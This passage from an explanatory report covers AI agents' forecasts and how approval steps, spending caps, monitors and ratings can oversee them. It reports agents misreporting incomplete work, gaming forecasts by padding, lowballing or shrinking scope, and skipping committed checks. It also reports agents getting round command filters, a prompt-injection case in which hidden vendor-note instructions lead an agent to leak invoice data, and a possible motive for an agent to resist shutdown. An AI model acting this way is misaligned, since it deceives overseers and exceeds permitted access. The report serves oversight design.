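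Jones, White and colleagues (2023), in *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades*, found no significant improvement in delays between the 1970s and the 2010s. The spread of total cost growth did narrow, which suggests extreme misses became less common. Some of this narrowing may be temporary, because many of the newest programmes were unfinished and could still overrun.

An earlier reform has a better record than Nunn-McCurdy. In 1969, the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, ended contracts that fixed a price for developing and producing a weapon before it existed, and required programmes to do more to test risky technology before entering full development. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) reports that average growth in unit cost fell from about 74% to 37%, mainly because fewer programmes had enormous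 overruns. It found no further significant reduction from the policy changes made between 1980 and 2009. Packard changed the contracts and the evidence that programmes needed for approval, while Nunn-McCurdy takes effect only after a forecast has failed.

### What happened to Sentinel

In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the Sentinel missile had a critical cost breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the estimated cost per unit had risen by at least 37%, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars. By July, the estimate for the whole programme had reached $140.9 billion. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, certified that Sentinel should continue, but he withdrew its development approval and ordered a restructuring.

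The review did lead to changes. The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman III missile silos, but many turned out to be too old or too expensive to upgrade. It now intends to build 450 new ones. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that more than a quarter of them could be on land the Air Force doesn't yet own.

Sentinel's final cost is still unknown. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) puts it at no less than $141 billion and reports that the first flight has slipped by about four years, to March 2028. In early December 2026, an official said that a new development approval was near (Wolfe, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, 2026).

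The threat of cancellation was weak because the Pentagon considered the missile essential and saw no acceptable cheaper alternative. An engineer's threat to cancel a half-finished migration is weak for the same reason. The law can force the Pentagon to reconsider a bad estimate, but it gives estimators little personal reason to avoid making one because it penalises the programme rather than the people who made the forecast.

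### Ratings that affect future contracts

Linking past performance to future work produced a much clearer improvement at Acea, an Italian utility. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, by Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, studies the effects of Acea's decision to rate the contractors that maintained its power grid. Acea had previously awarded contracts on price alone. It announced that each bid's score would combine the discount offered with the contractor's average audit result over the past year. The audit result had a weight of 25%, according to Bocconi University.

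If both parts of the score run from 0 to 100, a contractor rated 90 starts 10 points ahead of one rated 50. The lower-rated contractor would need to score about 13 points more on price to catch up, since price has a weight of 75%. Poor work therefore lowers a contractor's score at every later auction, and Acea doesn't have to prove intent.

Contractors' compliance with the audited safety and quality standards rose from 25% to 90%. *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, an earlier version of the study, covered 136 standards and found larger gains on those with more weight in the rating. Prices did not change significantly overall. Contractors bid lower just after the announcement, when they needed contracts to earn a rating, and some evidence suggests they bid higher once they had a good rating. Even on a high estimate of that increase, the benefit from fewer fatal accidents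 exceeded the cost.

This is strong evidence that contractors respond to ratings, but it comes from one company, Acea, which rated work rather than forecasts. A company could rate forecasts the same way, by giving less weight to the probabilities stated by an agent whose past forecasts were too high. Newcomers are a problem because they have no rating. Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) tested several rating schemes in a laboratory and found that some kept new suppliers out, while a well-designed one increased entry and quality without raising the buyer's costs. A company that rates AI agents will need such a scheme, since new models arrive every few months.

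### Penalties for false data and lawsuits over traffic

American law requires suppliers on many large contracts without price competition to give the government their cost data and certify that the data are accurate, complete and current. If the data are defective, the government can recover what it overpaid, with interest. A supplier that knowingly submits false data can owe up to three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. In 2024, the defence company Raytheon agreed to pay $428 million to settle allegations of false pricing data and double billing.

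The pricing law applies to facts but not to judgement. A supplier breaks it by reporting $1.5 million for a part when it has a $1 million quote, but not by adding a margin because it sincerely expects trouble. The law also targets inflated costs rather than understated ones. Settlements under the law recover money, but they don't show whether suppliers' estimates became more accurate. The distinction between fact and judgement would still be useful for overseeing AI agents. An engineer can't prove from one failed migration that an agent's 95% forecast was dishonest, but can check whether the agent omitted a failed test it had just run.

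Australian investors have sued over forecasts. Under Australian law, a forecast can be misleading if the forecaster had no reasonable grounds for it. Investors in Brisbane's Clem7 road tunnel saw forecasts that more than 90,000 vehicles a day would eventually use it. When the tunnel opened in 2010, fewer than 30,000 did at first, and its owner went into receivership the next year. The engineering firm AECOM, which was responsible for the traffic forecast, agreed in 2015 to pay US$201 million to settle claims by investors and the receivers.

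The tunnel case imposed a financial consequence for a bad forecast, but only about ten years after the forecast was made. It is hard to tell whether the case improved later forecasts, because governments and investors also became warier of traffic risk, and their caution may explain any better figures in later projects. The winner's curse also makes blame harder to assign, because the bidder that expects the most traffic can offer a government the best terms.

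### Post-audits of company investments

Many companies conduct post-audits, comparing an investment's results with the forecasts used to win its funding. In a 1991 study, Mary Myers, Lawrence Gordon and Michelle Hamer found that companies that adopted thorough post-audits went on to perform better. Gordon and Kimberly Smith reported a year later that the benefit depended on how well the auditing suited the company's circumstances, including how much more its managers knew than its owners.

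Both studies measured companies' performance, not the accuracy of their forecasts. Companies choose whether to audit, and well-run companies may be more likely to do so. Post-audits can also help without making anyone more honest, for example by showing managers which investments to abandon. The case for post-audits is plausible but much less certain than the case for Acea's ratings.

### How penalties change behaviour

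A penalty for exceeding a forecast encourages the agent to pad it. Suppose the agent loses permissions if it spends more than it forecast on the migration that could cost from $30 to $60. If it has no strong reason to want approval, its safest forecast is $60 or more. An engineer with a $50 limit would then refuse the plan, although it would cost $45 on average. Wanting approval gives the agent a reason to lowball instead, but nothing ensures that the two incentives cancel out.

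Penalising failure itself discourages worthwhile risks. A search index with a 60% chance of success gains the company $2,000 on average, but an agent that loses permissions after any failure has reason to propose only near-certain plans. The company should instead compare failures with the agent's forecasts.

Even a cautious agent will sometimes fail through bad luck. If it correctly forecasts a 95% chance of success for each of 20 independent tasks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. A company that tests a new batch of results every quarter, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will wrongly flag almost one in five accurate agents over a year.

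Some forecasts turn out wrong because of other people's decisions. The Pentagon planned to modernise 519 C-130 aircraft but, by its latest report, had bought only nine upgrades. Jones and colleagues report that the cost per unit rose from about $7 million to $255 million, largely because the development costs were spread over far fewer aircraft. The increase is therefore a poor measure of the original estimators' skill.

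Forecasters can also make a prediction come true by delivering less. McNicol notes that when budgets are tight, a problem that would otherwise raise a weapon's cost may instead reduce its performance. A migration agent could stay within $40 by converting only the active customer records and calling the archived ones a later phase. If the company measures downtime for one week, the agent could postpone a disruptive clean-up until the following week. The recorded forecast therefore needs to specify the scope and quality of the work, and the company should sometimes check results later than the agent expects.

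Penalties for harm can make people hide it. American aviation regulators address this by generally waiving penalties for accidental violations that pilots promptly report to a confidential NASA system. A company could similarly be more lenient about harm that the agent reports than about harm that an engineer discovers. It would still count both when judging the agent's forecasts, since otherwise the agent could avoid being marked down for a wrong forecast by promptly reporting the harm.

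### Who answers for an AI's forecast

Most of these consequences depend on people and companies wanting money, contracts or a good name. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that they are poorly suited to AI agents. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, relies on ending the relationship, legal penalties and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. An AI agent doesn't necessarily value money or reputation. Kolt warns that an agent built to value its own funds could have a conflict of interest with its user, and one built to value its freedom could have a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt adds that agents often fail from a lack of competence, which penalties don't fix.

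**Loss of permissions** works even if the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent's migrations fail too often, the company can stop accepting its forecasts and require a rehearsal on a copy of the database. This protects the company whether the agent understated the risks on purpose or didn't know about them, and the company can impose these restrictions the same day. However, the company loses the work the agent would have done. Kolt points out that ending an agent's role may be impractical where a lot depends on the agent.

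The restriction should apply to every copy of the model, since copies will tend to make the same mistakes. It is harder to decide whether a new version should inherit the old record. If it does, the company may reject a much better forecaster, but if it doesn't, a vendor can escape a bad record by releasing an update, much as weapons programmes escaped breaches by adopting new baselines. One compromise is to start the new version with limited permissions and expand them as its forecasts prove accurate.

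Retraining can correct the agent's forecasts, but usually only the developer can do it. The company can supply its records of forecasts and outcomes, provided the agent could not tamper with them. Retraining takes longer than removing permissions, and the company has to test the new version before trusting it. Retraining also costs the developer money, so the developer needs a reason to act on one customer's complaint.

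Liability can supply that reason, and Kolt lists it with inclusivity and visibility as one of three principles for governing agents. The developer decides whether training rewards approval, while the company using the agent sets the approval threshold and decides what information the agent sees. It makes sense for each to be liable for what it controls. The engineer who clicked "approve" may have had no practical way to check the forecast, which is a reason not to put the blame on them, even if doing so would be convenient.

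Courts have begun to hold the organisations that use AI responsible for what it tells people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a false statement about an existing policy, which is easier to prove wrong than a forecast.

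To decide whether an AI's forecast was unreasonable, a court would need evidence of how the agent arrived at it. Kolt notes that agents can keep detailed records automatically and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. If the developer had kept that version of the model, an investigator could have it forecast the same migration many times, with and without approval at stake, and compare the results. An investigator could not test the Clem7 tunnel's forecasters this way.

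A fixed-price contract could avoid much of this dispute. If the vendor sells the migration for $40, it pays for any overrun and so has its own reason to improve the agent's cost forecasts. This suits routine work, where the vendor can spread the risk over thousands of jobs. It may work less well for unfamiliar work. The Pentagon's average cost growth fell after Packard stopped making suppliers fix prices for weapons that nobody had yet built.

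## Designing the approval step for AI agents

Penalties and ratings may improve an agent's next forecast, but they can't undo a failed migration. A well-designed approval step can limit the harm from a wrong forecast. The designer must decide what the approver sees, which plans a person must approve, what an approval covers and when it expires.

### What the approver sees

Most approval prompts show only the next action, which can look harmless even when it completes something the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, a request that looks harmless on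 its own.

The researchers showed requests like this to 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. The fullest display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, added a statement of the consequence, placed above the buttons, to the facts in a plain log. In the invoice case, this statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The display linked each claim to the recorded events behind it and left the reviewer to judge whether the request broke the rules.

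| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

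Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each display.

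Unsafe requests are normally much rarer than in this study. Suppose one request in a thousand is unsafe and reviewers behave as the volunteers did. Reviewers would need almost five more hours to check a thousand requests with the ledger than with the short description. The ledger would prevent an average of 0.3 unsafe approvals and cause about 58 more refusals of safe requests. The fuller display is therefore best kept for actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

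The facts in the ledger come from software that records the agent's calls and the files they affect, never from the agent's account, because an agent that distorts its forecasts may also distort its description of what it has done. In OverclaimBench, four in five incomplete reviews ended with a misleading report. An approver should therefore be able to tell recorded facts from the agent's predictions at a glance.

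A trusted record can still have gaps. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, but when part of the record was missing, it caught only 63.8% of those that depended on earlier steps. The monitor reports missing evidence as "unknown" rather than safe. Letting it block actions without asking anyone cut the runs with an unauthorised effect from 110 of 240 to 13 across two agents, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 to 206.

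A plan can show what its predictions are based on, even though no record can confirm them in advance. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, built a review tool that labels each assumption by its support: evidence in the code, a named outside source, a check that has yet to be run, or nothing. The migration agent's assumption that no other job needs the customer table at night would be labeled as unsupported, so the engineer would know to question it.

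Sixteen developers reviewed one plan with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They made 20 requests for tests or evidence with Waypoint and 6 without it, and asked for 15 changes to the software's behaviour, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but their scores on a short quiz about the plan did not differ significantly, so a clearer plan can make approvers more confident without improving their understanding.

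### Why a high approval rate proves little

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports a similar danger in an experiment where 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stayed involved where necessary. But a plan that only seemed plausible could easily lead people to trust an agent they should have doubted.

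Companies can't tell from an approval rate whether reviewers are catching bad plans. HULA, a coding agent that works inside a company's issue tracker, needs an engineer's approval before it starts writing code. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans it generated successfully. Suppose 85% of those plans were good. A careful reviewer who approved 95% of the good plans and 8% of the bad ones would approve about 82% overall. So would a reviewer who approved 82% of plans without reading any of them. Almost 99% of the plans the careful reviewer approved would be good, compared with 85% of those the other reviewer approved. To tell the reviewers apart, the company needs to check how the approved plans turned out or test the reviewers with plans it knows are faulty.

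Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind on approvals of single actions. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. For the test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

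Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% is stronger evidence because the setting didn't change. It fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users seem to treat plans differently and reject 39% of them, though some of those rejections may only be requests for a revision.

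Attention may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during those months, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise. But the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality.

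Review times are another clue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. It also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should grant it. A product manager who has promised the new customer database to a client should therefore not approve the migration.

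### Which plans need a person

Asking about more actions can make an agent less safe because the approver's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that agents are safest when they ask about only some of their actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of them dangerous, and the approver has a 17% chance of catching a dangerous action in the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance after that. If the agent asks about every action, the approver has an 8% chance of catching the dangerous one. If the agent asks about only ten actions, chosen by a filter with a 90% chance of including the dangerous one, the approver's chance rises to about 15%. That is still poor, so the company can't rely on the approver alone.

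*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval. Measuring uncertainty by the agent's stated confidence is risky, because claiming 95% confidence would then help an agent avoid review as well as win approval. It is safer to use facts that software can check, such as whether a plan deletes data, opens a new system or costs more than a set amount.

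Those checks should look at what an action does, since different commands can have the same effect. An agent barred from using the usual delete command can still delete a file with a short Python program. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of those reports, 52 involved filters that checked the wording of a command and missed its effect.

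People could also write their own rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the agent's 18 scripted actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action, and another only those that a model passed on to them. A third group first wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

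People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, while those who reviewed each action blocked 60% and those with the automated reviewer blocked 54%. After adjustment, the rule writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed each action. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when the agent asked.

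The experiment can't show why people approved so many requests. The four categories were broad, so "never" would often have blocked useful actions too. The exception was private data, where every request went beyond the task, yet 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. Salerno and colleagues add that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

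### What an approval covers

An approval can permit a whole plan and still set limits that software enforces. A spending cap stops the agent at a set amount, and restricted access keeps it out of systems not listed in the plan. These limits work even if nobody knows whether the agent's forecast was honest. They can't replace every forecast, because software can't enforce a prediction such as a 95% chance of success.

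A cap on spending can also discourage agents from understating costs. Suppose a migration is equally likely to cost anything from $30 to $60, and the company stops it when spending reaches the agent's forecast. An agent that forecasts $40 will run out of money two times in three, so an agent trained to finish its tasks has a reason to forecast more. But a cap that tight would have stopped eight of the ten past migrations in the earlier example, including those with honest forecasts. A cap 80% above the forecast would have stopped only one, though it gives the agent less reason to avoid a low forecast.

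*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt et al., 2026) tested enforced limits in a chemistry laboratory. An agent chose which of 28 samples to measure as it looked for the best way to make a dye. A researcher approved the goal, the method, the permitted samples and a maximum number of measurements, and the agent then worked without asking about each one. It submitted 13 samples during one stretch of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. Over the campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including one made before the researcher had switched the agent on. The agent never exceeded its measurement limit.

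The size of the budget also affected how the agent worked. In later simulations with the same data, the agent usually found the best sample at about its seventh measurement when it couldn't afford to measure them all. In the one simulation where the budget covered all 28, it went through the plate in order and reached the best sample at the 21st measurement. A single simulation may not be typical, but a generous cap meant as a safety margin could change how an agent spends money.

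Limits depend on ordinary details of the software. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists rules for the program that runs an agent. For example, the program should count each billed request exactly once, record side effects before they happen and keep permanent permissions where the model can't change them. Joshi's own program passed those three checks but failed 14 of the 30 checks on the full list, and five more went untested. One failure was in how it read commands before deciding whether they needed approval.

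In staged approval, the approver permits one part of the work at a time. This gives the approver better information, because a cost forecast made halfway through can use what the agent has already spent. It helps only if the work can be stopped between stages without much loss. An approver who can stop a data migration only after half the customer records are in a new format has little real choice, so the risky steps should come as late as possible.

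When an action can be undone, the approver can judge its actual effect. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same as without YoloFS, and needed the user less often.

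This protection is limited because a file system can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Among the misuse reports where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the user could recover, 40% involved harm that was at least partly permanent.

### When an approval lapses

An engineer's approval covers only the version of the plan they reviewed, not later changes by the agent. *AppLooper* (2026) ties every check and approval to one version of the software, and Waypoint keeps a read-only copy of the plan the developer accepted. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again whenever the scope, assumptions or evidence change.

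Keeping a fixed copy of the plan also lets the company check whether the agent did what it committed to. In the Waypoint study, agents later carried out all 32 plans. They followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, and 11 of the 18 that developers had added to ordinary plans. Most of the commitments they broke in the ordinary plans were to run tests or checks. Waypoint also gave the agents extra instructions for carrying out the plans, so the fixed copy may not explain the difference. All 32 resulting versions passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, but those tests would not have revealed a skipped check.

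Software can suspend an approval automatically when costs pass a limit or the agent needs a new system. This resembles the American law on weapons overruns, except that the agent has to stop before it spends the extra money. As under that law, the company should also compare costs with the original forecast.

The laboratory experiment shows why the procedure also needs a way to amend a campaign after approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into its records without passing through the approval step. The agent used 20 measurements, which was within the original limit.

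### The migration from forecast to score

The migration agent's first plan is to copy the customer table, convert the records, switch the application over at 1:30 a.m. and delete the old table. It forecasts a 95% chance of success, a cost of $40, no downtime and no effect on other services. Before an engineer reads the plan, software prompts the agent to replace the prediction about other services with one the company can measure, and the agent predicts that the billing service will respond no more than 5% slower over the following week.

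The company then makes a separate estimate from its own records. Of the last 40 database jobs that the agent gave a 95% chance of success, 30 succeeded, so the engineer uses 75%. The cost record suggests budgeting $72, which leaves about an 18% chance of an overrun. A simple program also searches the database log and finds the 2:00 a.m. reporting job.

At 75%, the original plan loses the company an average of $500, because a failure costs $8,000. Much of that cost arises because the old table has gone. The engineer asks for a second version with three stages:

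1. During the afternoon, the agent converts a copy of the records while customers continue to use the old table.
2. At 2:30 a.m., after the reporting job, it copies any recent changes and switches the application to the new table.
3. After a week, it may ask for permission to delete the old table.

Suppose that keeping the old table cuts the cost of a failure to $1,000, because the application can switch back to it. With a 75% chance of success, the plan now gains the company an average of $1,250. Its break-even chance of success falls from 80% to 33%, so the decision depends much less on how accurate the agent's forecast is.

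The engineer could also rehearse the whole migration on a separate test system. Suppose rehearsals would reveal 15 of the 25 failures expected in a hundred such plans, and the engineer would refuse those 15 plans. The table leaves out the cost of the rehearsals.

| Design | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|
| Original plan | −$500 |
| Original plan after a rehearsal | $700 |
| Old table kept for a week | $1,250 |
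| Old table kept, after a rehearsal | $1,400 |

A rehearsal adds $1,200 to the value of the original plan, but only $150 if the company keeps the old table. In that case, the rehearsal would be worth doing if the agent could run it alone for $50, but not if it took an engineer's afternoon, worth $400.

The engineer approves the first two stages of version two for the next two nights. The software caps the work at $72 and reserves another $15 for undoing it. The agent can write to the new table and change which table the application uses, but it cannot delete the old table or open the payments database. If the billing service slows by more than 5% for ten minutes after the switch, monitoring software that the agent can't alter switches the application back. The approval lapses if the agent changes a step or anyone else changes the structure of the customer table.

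| Part | What it catches | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable forecast | Promises too vague to check | Problems the agent does not know about or leaves out | A few minutes |
| Separate estimate and log search | Habitual optimism and the reporting job | Problems with no precedent or trace in the log | Ten minutes, and a start one hour later |
| Engineer's review | Unsupported assumptions and missing checks | Errors in a plan that looks plausible | About 18 minutes |
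| Spending cap and restricted access | Runaway costs and use of other systems | Mistakes made within the limits | None usually, or perhaps an hour if the agent reaches the cap |
| Automatic switch back | A visible slowdown | Wrong data that looks normal | A lost night after a real problem or a false alarm |
| Old table kept for a week | Errors that appear within the week | Errors that appear only in month-end invoices | A week, and a second approval of about five minutes |
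| Record and score | Repeated exaggeration | A single misleading forecast | None for this migration |

Most of the spending happens in the afternoon, when the engineer is at work and stopping does no harm. If the agent reaches the $72 cap, the engineer can look at the converted records and decide whether to continue. If it requests access to the payments database at 3:00 a.m., the software denies it and leaves the old table in use. The company loses a night, but the engineer does not have to choose between granting risky access and leaving the records in two formats.

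Suppose the migration succeeds, costs $58 and slows the billing service by 3%. The company compares these results with the first forecast. The success forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, but the company still needs about 14 results to tell a 95% success rate from 75%. The cost was 45% above the forecast, and the company records the overrun for use in the next estimate.

If the cap had stopped the work, the company should record the migration as unfinished at $72, because the full cost would be unknown. Recording the cap as the final cost would make later forecasts look more accurate than they were. For example, the largest overrun among the ten past migrations was 150%. If a cap had stopped that job at an 80% overrun and the company had recorded that as the final cost, the average overrun would have fallen from 40% to 33%. The company should also count a migration that the monitoring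 software reversed as a failure, even if a second attempt succeeds the next night.

This procedure takes about 25 minutes of an engineer's time, which is reasonable for a migration that could cost thousands of dollars if it fails, but would be wasteful for rewording a button. For a change like that, the company could let the agent go ahead within fixed limits, keep the previous version and check a random sample of the results.
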